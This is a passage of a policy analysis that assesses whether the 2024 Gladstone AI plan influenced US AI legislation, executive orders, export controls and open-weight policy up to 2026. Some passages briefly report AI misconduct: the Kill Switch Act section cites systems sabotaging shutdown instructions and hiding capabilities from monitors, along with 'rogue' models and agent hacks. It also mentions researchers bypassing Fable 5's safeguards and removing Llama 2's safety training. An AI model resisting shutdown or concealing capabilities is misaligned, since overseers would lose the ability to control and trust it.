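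This suggests that the plan may have influenced the bill, but doesn't establish it. Senators could have heard Beall's argument or read the plan, but nobody has said publicly that they did. By 2025 these terms were common among people who worried about advanced AI. The bill also covers damage to civil liberties and labour markets, which the plan deliberately left out, and the Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) lists both among the main reasons for it. In a 2025 comment, Edouard Harris wrote that whole government offices now took AGI seriously, but even he called *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, the biggest single turning point.

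The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it. *S. 2938*, the bill's entry on the tracking site Legisletter, lists no action since.

### Powers to halt a model

Two bills of July 2026 would give the government something like the emergency powers Gladstone proposed. The lead sponsor of the broader one, the FRONTIER Act, is Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and its five original cosponsors include Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had released a draft in June, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

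The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes tiers that, like Gladstone's, begin with training compute. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report serious safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need continuous assessment by an independent verifier. The government would license the verifiers but not the developers.

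One advantage of this approach is that a limit based on spending does not become outdated whenever somebody finds a better algorithm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, had argued that frontier rules should depend on characteristics of the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research or compute, and not on those of each model. But under a spending limit, a small company with very efficient methods could build a dangerous model and stay in the lowest tier. Gladstone's benchmark test was supposed to catch this kind of company. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise its thresholds by rule, but a regulator trying to preserve a breakout timeline would need to lower them, and the summary mentions no power to do so.

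If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause at least fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are crimes.

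These powers are similar in reach to those Gladstone proposed, since they can stop a company from training a model, but they are better protected against misuse. The bill includes no general moratorium. The summary does not mention the Gladstone plan, though it names the California, New York and Illinois laws whose areas of regulation the bill would take over.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote the narrower bill, the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it once it determined that a serious incident had occurred outside testing. Such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its capabilities from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths through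 behaviour its developer did not intend. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime.

The bill applies to systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. At an illustrative $2 an hour for each of the chips described earlier, $100 million buys about 7×10²⁵ operations. If the price halves, the same amount buys twice as many operations, so the threshold rises as computing gets cheaper. Here too, a threshold based on a breakout calculation would fall instead.

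The clear public origin of this bill is OpenAI's admission about its models, not the Gladstone report. The sponsors acted in light of that admission, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Two weeks later, Lieu said that further hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill's text does not mention Gladstone AI, but bills seldom cite the reports behind them, so the sponsors' own account of why they acted is stronger evidence of the bill's origin.

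Neither bill got far in the House that summer. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

### A ban and a deadlock

The proposal closest to Gladstone's top tier came from the left. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department would have Cabinet rank and police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Gladstone had also asked for a new regulator and a prohibition, but its ban applied above a compute threshold that was supposed to move as safety research progressed, rather than to a kind of AI. Roll Call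 linked the Sanders and Casar proposal to calls from industry and government for a pause in the most advanced development. By then many advocates of stopping were more prominent than Gladstone, a four-person company.

The bipartisan negotiations in the Senate seemed more likely to produce a law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, given the government power to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The duty of care and the power to block models are also in Gladstone's fourth line of effort, but both are standard tools of regulation that senators hardly needed Gladstone to suggest.

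Gold (2026) wrote in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, but that their bill still seemed the most likely route to a law that year. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles for legislation, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

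The measures Congress has considered since 2024 are generally weaker than a Gladstone licence. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published during the 2026 debates by ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, found that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks involved. Gladstone's third tier would have required this before a developer could train the model.

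Wheatley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that members of both parties formed a caucus in November 2026 to write AI safety legislation. By early December Congress had passed no law to license frontier developers, require federal evaluation of their models or let officials halt a dangerous model.

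## Interim safeguards under presidential powers

Harris and colleagues thought AI was developing so fast that ordinary policymaking "could be overtaken by events", so their first line of effort relies on the president and federal agencies, which could act without waiting for Congress. In 2026 the Trump administration did act without a new law.

### An observatory, a task force and temporary rules

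A president can create the proposed AI Observatory and AI Safety Task Force by order, but can impose the RADA safeguards on private companies only if an existing law allows it. The most obvious such law was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. The Act is a better basis for requiring companies to report on their models than for requiring them to make those models safe. Harris and colleagues accepted that existing powers might have gaps, and wanted Congress to fill them later. Until then, the fallback was to ask companies to cooperate. President Biden had already tried this in July 2023, when seven AI companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release.

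The third line of effort covers the research and standards that such rules depend on. The research would include alignment methods that would still work on an AGI. Without standards, an official could order a developer to make a model safe but could not explain what counted as safe or how to check it.

### What already existed

The government had begun much of this work before Gladstone AI delivered the plan. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. They had to report on the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release the model. The order also dealt with privacy, discrimination and lost jobs, according to *Executive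 Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies.

Days later the administration announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute was to test advanced models and write guidance for developers, which is a large part of what the third line of effort proposes. By February 2024 it had a director and a consortium of more than two hundred organisations, including Gladstone AI. Harris and colleagues probably had it in mind when they wrote that "recently established" offices could take over some of the plan's functions, so the government's work may have influenced the plan here rather than the reverse.

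Officials did a good deal more after February 2024, but the dates alone don't show that the plan influenced them. The institute agreed in August 2024 to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In October the White House (2024) issued a national security memorandum with measures to protect the country's AI industry, "in line with Executive Order 14110". Biden's order, signed four months before Gladstone AI delivered its plan, had already required that memorandum.

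An order with a timetable keeps producing new measures for a year or more, regardless of what is published in the meantime. A measure would be evidence of Gladstone's influence only if it went beyond the order in a direction the plan proposed, for example by requiring permission where the order required only reporting. The Biden administration adopted no such measure. Gladstone's briefings began before the order, so they could have influenced its drafting, but no public evidence connects them to the text.

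### Revocation and a new name

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. This was on 20 January 2025, almost eleven months after Gladstone AI delivered its plan. Three days later he signed a second order, in which he called earlier AI policies "barriers to American AI innovation" and gave officials 180 days to write their own action plan. CustomsMobile, a trade-law site, reproduces the second order's text.

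The revocation ended the reporting duty, which was the requirement in force closest to a RADA safeguard. If the finished plan had any influence on the new administration at this point, it was not enough to keep that duty in place.

The AI Safety Institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its mission. It was to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, all of which fall under what Gladstone called weaponization. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

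The action plan followed in July 2025 and gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, according to *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, a statement by the AI policy think tank IAPS. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists evaluations and interpretability (research into how a model arrives at its answers) among the plan's priorities. The plan also recommended a government programme on methods for controlling AI systems. It overlaps with the third line of effort more than the administration's deregulatory language would suggest. But these research topics were already established, and the plan set no budget for them.

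### Mythos and the June order

Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Banks, hospitals and utilities could use it to repair their systems. Attackers could also use it to freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Within weeks, people close to the president were discussing rules stricter than anything Biden had imposed. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". According to Just Security, Mike Posner of New York University and several others had already proposed something similar. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI review their models before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

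In late May, Trump pulled an executive order hours before he was due to sign it, worried that it could slow American companies in their race with China. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. The Brennan Center reported that officials cut this to 30 days, after which David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, dropped his opposition. The order Trump signed on 2 June was otherwise almost identical, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

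The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process, starting with secret tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, would then decide how well a model had to perform to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It could also help officials choose those partners. They might include operators of critical infrastructure, who would get time to repair their systems before attackers had the same tool.

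Every step the order sets out for developers is voluntary. The order gives no official the power to stop a release, and a separate clause bars using it to justify mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that the government would nonetheless be building what a mandatory system needs, and on a firmer basis than Biden's order. The argument has some merit, because Biden's threshold counted the operations used to train a model, while the NSA's tests measure what the model can do. But the tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking would not be covered even if it was good at designing pathogens or resisted being shut down.

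### Anthropic withdraws two models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small group of partners working on defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

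Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the letter to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's unwillingness to address the government's concerns. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can respond badly to a minor problem. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the problem was minor.

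Commerce used an "is informed" notice, a confidential letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The administration thus imposed a licence on two models ten days after Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement, although the licence formally covered only foreign access.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from everywhere. Export law covers the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States, but Fable 5 users get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train a rival model (distillation). The essay argues that this is a stretch, because export rules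 do not normally treat merely potential access as a release. Legion Legaltech, a company, made similar arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June.

Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

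### GPT-5.6, a secret framework and a task force

OpenAI received no such letter, but on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the White House's request, in consultation with the White House science and technology office and the national cyber director. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis company RANE (2026). By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch.

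The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework for developers in early August but did not publish it. Two months later, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it.

Trump then turned to more public measures. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

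On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force would consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

### Who tests, and what a company can refuse

Responsibility for testing is split among several agencies. The June order directs the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up the secret tests jointly, with Commerce only consulted. Yet Commerce issued the letter of 12 June, before the new process could have started. Commerce's testers at CAISI then examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that the testers found both extraordinarily strong.

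The Brennan Center doubted that the agencies could do the job. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. The Treasury knows how to protect banks but has little experience with frontier AI.

The June order and the June dispute also concerned different tests. A capability test measures what a model can do, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to make the model do something its developer has tried to block. The order provides for secret capability tests, but Amazon's researchers had found a weakness in the safeguards. They found it after release, even though Anthropic had worked with the US government and others to test those safeguards for thousands of hours beforehand. Even if the order's process had been finished, it might not have prevented the dispute.

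There was also no agreed way to judge how serious such a weakness was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same as Amazon's discovery, so it would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. Gladstone had recommended, in its third line of effort, that the government write this kind of standard, but in June 2026 the companies were writing it themselves, after the government had already acted.

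Whether a company can refuse to take part depends on the consequences of refusing. Just Security observed that the June order invokes no statute that would support compulsory permits, and expected courts to block any attempt to impose them without one. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that after 12 June every developer knew what might happen if it turned down a request. The think tank conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It mainly objected that one president could now decide, in secret and without a law, when companies may release their models.

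The end of the Anthropic dispute supports this reading. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models, quick reports on serious bypasses, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for the testers' research. It presented these as its own commitments. But according to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Commerce had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several undertakings, including to detect and address security problems proactively. A developer can still legally decline the framework, but it cannot count on releasing a model that worries officials.

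### The plan and the later measures compared

The table sets the proposals in the first and third lines of effort beside their nearest equivalents, leaving aside the controls on chips.

| Proposal of 2024 | Before the plan | Nearest later measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Observatory | AI Safety Institute | CAISI and the NSA's tests | Test individual models; the Observatory would follow the whole field |
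| Mandatory RADA safeguards | Reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Voluntary early access; export controls on two models | No standing duties for developers |
| AI Safety Task Force | White House AI Council | Super Intelligence Force | No mandatory safeguards to oversee |
| Federal safety research | Some research grants | Research priorities in the 2025 action plan | No budget in the action plan |
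| Safety and security standards | NIST's voluntary guidance | The NSA's threshold; the companies' draft on bypasses | Secret or voluntary |

Every proposal has some counterpart in the third column, but the second column shows that most of these later measures continue, revive or replace something the Biden administration was doing before February 2024. That makes it much less likely that the government was carrying out a weak version of the plan.

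The details of Trump's June order also suggest that it was not based on the plan. The order uses neither of the plan's distinctive labels, "RADA safeguards" and "AI Observatory", and cites no reports. Its key terms, "covered frontier model" and "trusted partners", do not appear in the plan's executive summary. The order does not mention loss of control, which is half of Gladstone's case. Gladstone also wanted the government to impose interim rules on developers, which the order expressly avoids doing.

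In both of its June statements, Anthropic called its layered safeguards "defense in depth", which is also the title of the Gladstone report. But security engineers were using the phrase long before 2024, and Anthropic was describing its own product, not government policy.

The June order also has a better documented origin. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the order's approach. That work would have started around 21 April, soon after the Mythos announcement. The company named the government bodies involved, including the Treasury, Commerce, national security agencies, and the offices of the national cyber director and the White House's science adviser. It did not name the State Department, which had commissioned the Gladstone report.

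### Anticipating a measure and causing it

Harris and colleagues expected that the executive branch would have to act before Congress did, and allowed it up to three years, until about February 2027. The June order and the export controls came within that period, 27 months after they delivered the plan. They also warned that existing powers might have gaps, and the dispute over whether a chat with Fable 5 is an export is a good example.

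But the forecast could have come true without anybody in government having read it. On the public evidence, the plan supplied nothing that officials could not easily have found elsewhere. If Gladstone AI had never written it, officials in June 2026 would still have had a reason to act, because Mythos had alarmed them, and the company that made Mythos would still have been advising them. They would also have had export law, a testing centre inherited from Biden and several public proposals for reviewing models before release.

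The forecast was also less accurate about how the government would act. Harris and colleagues wanted standing rules in place before a dangerous model appeared, so that developers would know their duties. In 2026 officials dealt with one model at a time, after a company had built it and, with Fable 5, after the public had begun to use it. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and fair process set out in law. This proposal is closer to what Gladstone had asked for than anything the administration did in June.

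The framework that officials finished in August could still draw on the Gladstone plan. Officials had to decide what developers should hand over, who should test it and what should happen if a model failed, and the plan includes proposals on all three. Until the administration publishes the framework, outsiders cannot check whether officials used any of them.

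## Restrictions on publishing model weights and research

The 2024 Gladstone report proposed that the government consider barring developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, because nobody can cut off users who run a model on their own machines. Anthropic could obey the export controls of June 2026 because it ran Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its own systems and could cut users off.

### The proposed ban

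According to TIME, the full plan called on the authorities to "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences. The ban would have complemented the licensing scheme, which required third-tier developers to protect their weights from theft.

The public summary leaves out the ban. In it, Harris and colleagues observed only that the AI supply chain is especially prone to proliferation "in the case of open-access AI models". Officials who read only the summary would have learned about the problem but not the proposed ban. The press did report the ban, including The Decoder in *Banning open source AI models*. The report asked officials only to consider a ban, but Edouard Harris evidently regarded this as a recommendation, since he described it to TIME as "an extremely challenging recommendation to make".

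The authors told TIME they were swayed by how cheaply users can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) later collected much of the evidence for and against restricting the publication of weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, without making the model less capable.

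Users can also get around the safeguards of a closed model, for instance with clever prompts, but its developer can watch for this and respond. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

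Publication is also irreversible, which makes testing a model beforehand much less reassuring. A developer would have to find out how dangerous other people could make the model by training it further, possibly with methods not yet invented. Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that no one knew how to do this. He wanted controls early so that developers could eventually publish more powerful models safely, which sounds more like a pause than a permanent ban. But without a way to test for the danger, it is unclear what would end the pause.

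### Limits on research

Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on compute. TIME reported that the plan therefore also proposed that the new federal agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient.

One of the plan's examples was FlashAttention, a method that reorganises a model's calculations so that chips spend less time moving data. A developer who uses it can train the same model on the same chips in less time. Academics developed and published it, and the plan expressed concern that such research often takes place outside the major laboratories. A licensing agency would therefore have had to regulate university researchers as well as a few large companies.

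Harris and colleagues conceded that such limits might harm the American AI industry and prove unfeasible. Their doubts were justified, because an efficiency method is often a short idea that a competent engineer can rebuild from a description, and researchers in other countries would still publish theirs. The large American laboratories would also continue to find such methods privately, so the limits would mostly have hurt everyone outside them.

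No later federal policy described here restricts the publication of AI research. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA reproduces, the Trump administration moved towards more openness, at least for data. It wanted federally funded researchers to disclose non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in the research.

### The case for open models

Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that he and his co-authors had spent a long time looking for alternatives to a ban. He argued that the risks of open models come to outweigh the benefits as the models become more powerful.

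Publishing model weights has considerable benefits. Academics who cannot afford to train a large model can study one in detail, including for safety research. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. Small firms can build products without paying for training, which cost about $100 million for GPT-4. NTIA also noted that defenders can adapt open models to detect cyberattacks.

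The limited reach of US law is a more serious problem for the ban. Greg Allen told TIME that he sympathised with the concern about open models, but asked whether a ban would simply send the open-source community to Europe. NTIA also worried that investment and talent would move abroad, and added that the risks would persist if other countries capable of building such models did not restrict them too. Some people who wrote to the agency also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

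These replies show that an American ban would prevent harm only if American developers were well ahead of everyone else willing to publish, but they do not show that publishing a dangerous model is safe.

### The Commerce Department's report

In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models and advise him on policy. The department's NTIA published its request for public comments on 26 February 2024, the day Gladstone AI delivered its plan. The agency received 332 responses and published its report in July.

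NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. According to its fact sheet, the agency advised monitoring the risks and refraining from restrictions on "currently available systems" (NTIA). The report was advice to the president and had no legal force. It barely examined the legal basis for any future restriction.

This conclusion depended heavily on how NTIA measured risk. It considered only "marginal" risk, the risk that publishing weights adds to what already exists. A risk counted only if it was greater than each of the risks from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation. In mid-2024 it was hard for any model to meet all three conditions. NTIA found, for example, that no existing model gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could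 get from the internet.

Harris and colleagues began from the worst case and wanted a wide margin of safety. Under their approach, a regulator restricts first and relaxes the rules as evidence of safety comes in, whereas NTIA wanted evidence of danger before it would restrict anything. NTIA acknowledged that it might get that evidence only after somebody had published the dangerous model.

NTIA's solution was to watch closed models for early warning. Open models tend to match the abilities of closed ones after a delay, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". One respondent put the delay at about a year and a half, and another at six months to a year. If a closed model showed a dangerous new ability, officials would have roughly that long to stop anyone from publishing a model that shared it. The idea is sensible, but the time is short. Commerce took nine months just to produce the report,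 and NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

NTIA illustrated the last step with a grid for weapons. Its two axes are the education a person would need to build a weapon with a model's help and how tightly the law controls the materials. If building the weapon took a specialised doctorate and materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. If a hobbyist could build it with materials from the same supplier, the grid's only option is to restrict access to that class of model. In easier cases, officials could restrict the materials instead. The grid was only an example, but it is more precise about when to act than anything in Gladstone's public summary.

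NTIA's report is one of the more likely places for the Gladstone plan to have had an influence. Biden's order required Commerce to consult the Secretary of State, whose department had just received the plan, so officials had an obvious reason to pass it on. NTIA also agreed with Gladstone that users can easily remove safeguards and that nobody can recall published weights, but researchers had demonstrated the first point in 2023, and both were common in the debate. NTIA's first two hundred endnotes cite the think tanks RAND and CNAS and many companies, but not Gladstone AI. In one endnote, NTIA calls loss of control an "as-yet speculative risk" and says that it cannot yet discuss it meaningfully. If anyone at State did pass on the plan, NTIA still did not take up this risk, which is half of Gladstone's case.

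### From monitoring to encouragement

In January 2025, as part of a larger rule on AI chips, Commerce required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Unlike NTIA's report, the rule was binding. It addressed Gladstone's fear that foreign states would obtain American weights, but it exempted models whose weights were public. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

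In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the administration wrote that open models help start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and that they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It left the decision to publish to each developer and said the government should create "a supportive environment" for open models. The passage sets no level of danger at which the government would intervene. A year earlier, NTIA had proposed to monitor open models and prepare for possible restrictions. Under the plan, it would help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

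The Action Plan's support for open-weight models clearly went against Gladstone's recommendation, though the practical support was modest. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in *The AI Action Plan*, an article in its AI Safety Newsletter, that the specific measures mostly gave resources to academics, who were unlikely to build frontier models. The plan set priorities for federal agencies and imposed no duties on developers, who were already free to publish their weights.

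IST, a security and technology think tank, saw a tension between two of the Action Plan's recommendations, promoting open weights and investing in ways to control AI. It argued that the success of open-source software is a poor guide to open weights because software and model weights are fundamentally different. This is a good objection, because programmers can find and fix flaws by reading open-source code, but nobody can find a dangerous ability in the same way by reading a model's billions of numbers. Releasing a corrected version also doesn't change the copies people already have.

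Proposals for a compromise were still appearing in 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) proposed tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. Developers could share more capable models under the right conditions but would withhold them where there was a credible threat of misuse. This is close to what Edouard Harris said he wanted in the long run, and it depends on the same missing tests.

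### Chinese models in American companies

By late 2026 Congress had a different concern about open weights, American companies' use of Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the practice, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They chose the Chinese models for their low price, ease of customisation and good performance.

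The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. Their report has no legal force, so it changes nothing for these companies unless Congress or a federal agency acts on it.

Both sides of the 2024 argument can cite this. Allen had warned that open development might move abroad, and American companies were now relying on Chinese open models even though the United States had never banned its own. A ban would have left them with fewer American alternatives. On the other hand, CNAS had told NTIA in 2024 that leading Chinese laboratories used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build similarly capable models. Tighter American controls might have slowed them. But much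 of what they borrowed was method, so a ban on publishing weights would not have been enough without limits on research. Gladstone had proposed such limits but thought they might be unworkable.

The chairs' concern overlaps only slightly with Gladstone's. Both involve a decision that is hard to undo, but the chairs meant a company's dependence on a supplier, which it can end with enough time and money. Gladstone mainly feared that anyone could turn a published model into a weapon, whichever country it came from. The chairs' main objection would not apply if an American company published the same weights, and they wanted more American models. Their recommendations therefore suggest that the plan was not their source, and no public evidence connects the two.

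## Chip controls and an international agency

An American ban on open weights would do little if developers elsewhere could train and publish equally powerful models. The Gladstone plan therefore sought to constrain developers outside the United States through controls on hardware. According to TIME, the report described high-end chips as a significant bottleneck in AI progress and argued that regulating their spread might be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety.

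Anyone can copy model weights or an algorithm for almost nothing, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. *On the Gladstone Report* says the plan's survey found that most of the countries that matter in the supply chain are US allies. Gladstone AI also warned that nobody can take back hardware, or the ability to make it, once it has spread. It therefore put export controls among the plan's earliest steps and left a permanent control regime with allies for the last line of effort.

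### What a chip can reveal

Gladstone AI recommended that the government explore granting export licences only for chips with built-in monitoring that would show whether somebody was using them in a large training run. It hoped this would help enforce limits on training abroad.

Such a monitor could work because a large training run, unlike most other uses of chips, keeps thousands of them running near full speed for weeks and constantly exchanging data. Each chip could count its operations, note which other chips it communicates with, and sign the record with a secret key so that the owner cannot alter it. Inspectors would add up the records. They might still confuse a training run with a large scientific simulation, and they would miss any chips that lacked the monitor. An owner could also try to disguise a run by splitting it among several sites.

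Checking a chip's location is simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no further away than

d = v × t ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways, and so it cannot be in mainland China. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Engineers have demonstrated this kind of check on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

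A location check does not show who is using the chip or for what. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country, where every chip would pass the check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls such remote access a path of least resistance around controls on physical chips. If the owner disconnects a chip from the network, officials learn only that it has stopped responding. A smuggler who managed to extract the chip's secret key could use another device to respond in its place.

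### Controls before and after the plan

The United States was already restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019. In October 2022, the month the State Department put out its tender for the Gladstone report, the government added broad controls on advanced chips. Nvidia continued to sell Chinese customers slightly slower chips that the Commerce Department said offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the department extended the controls to many more chips and machines, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) recounts in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

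Harris and colleagues recommended tighter controls four months later, endorsing a policy that officials had already tightened once. Officials updated the controls again in December 2024 and January 2025, but they could easily have done so without the plan.

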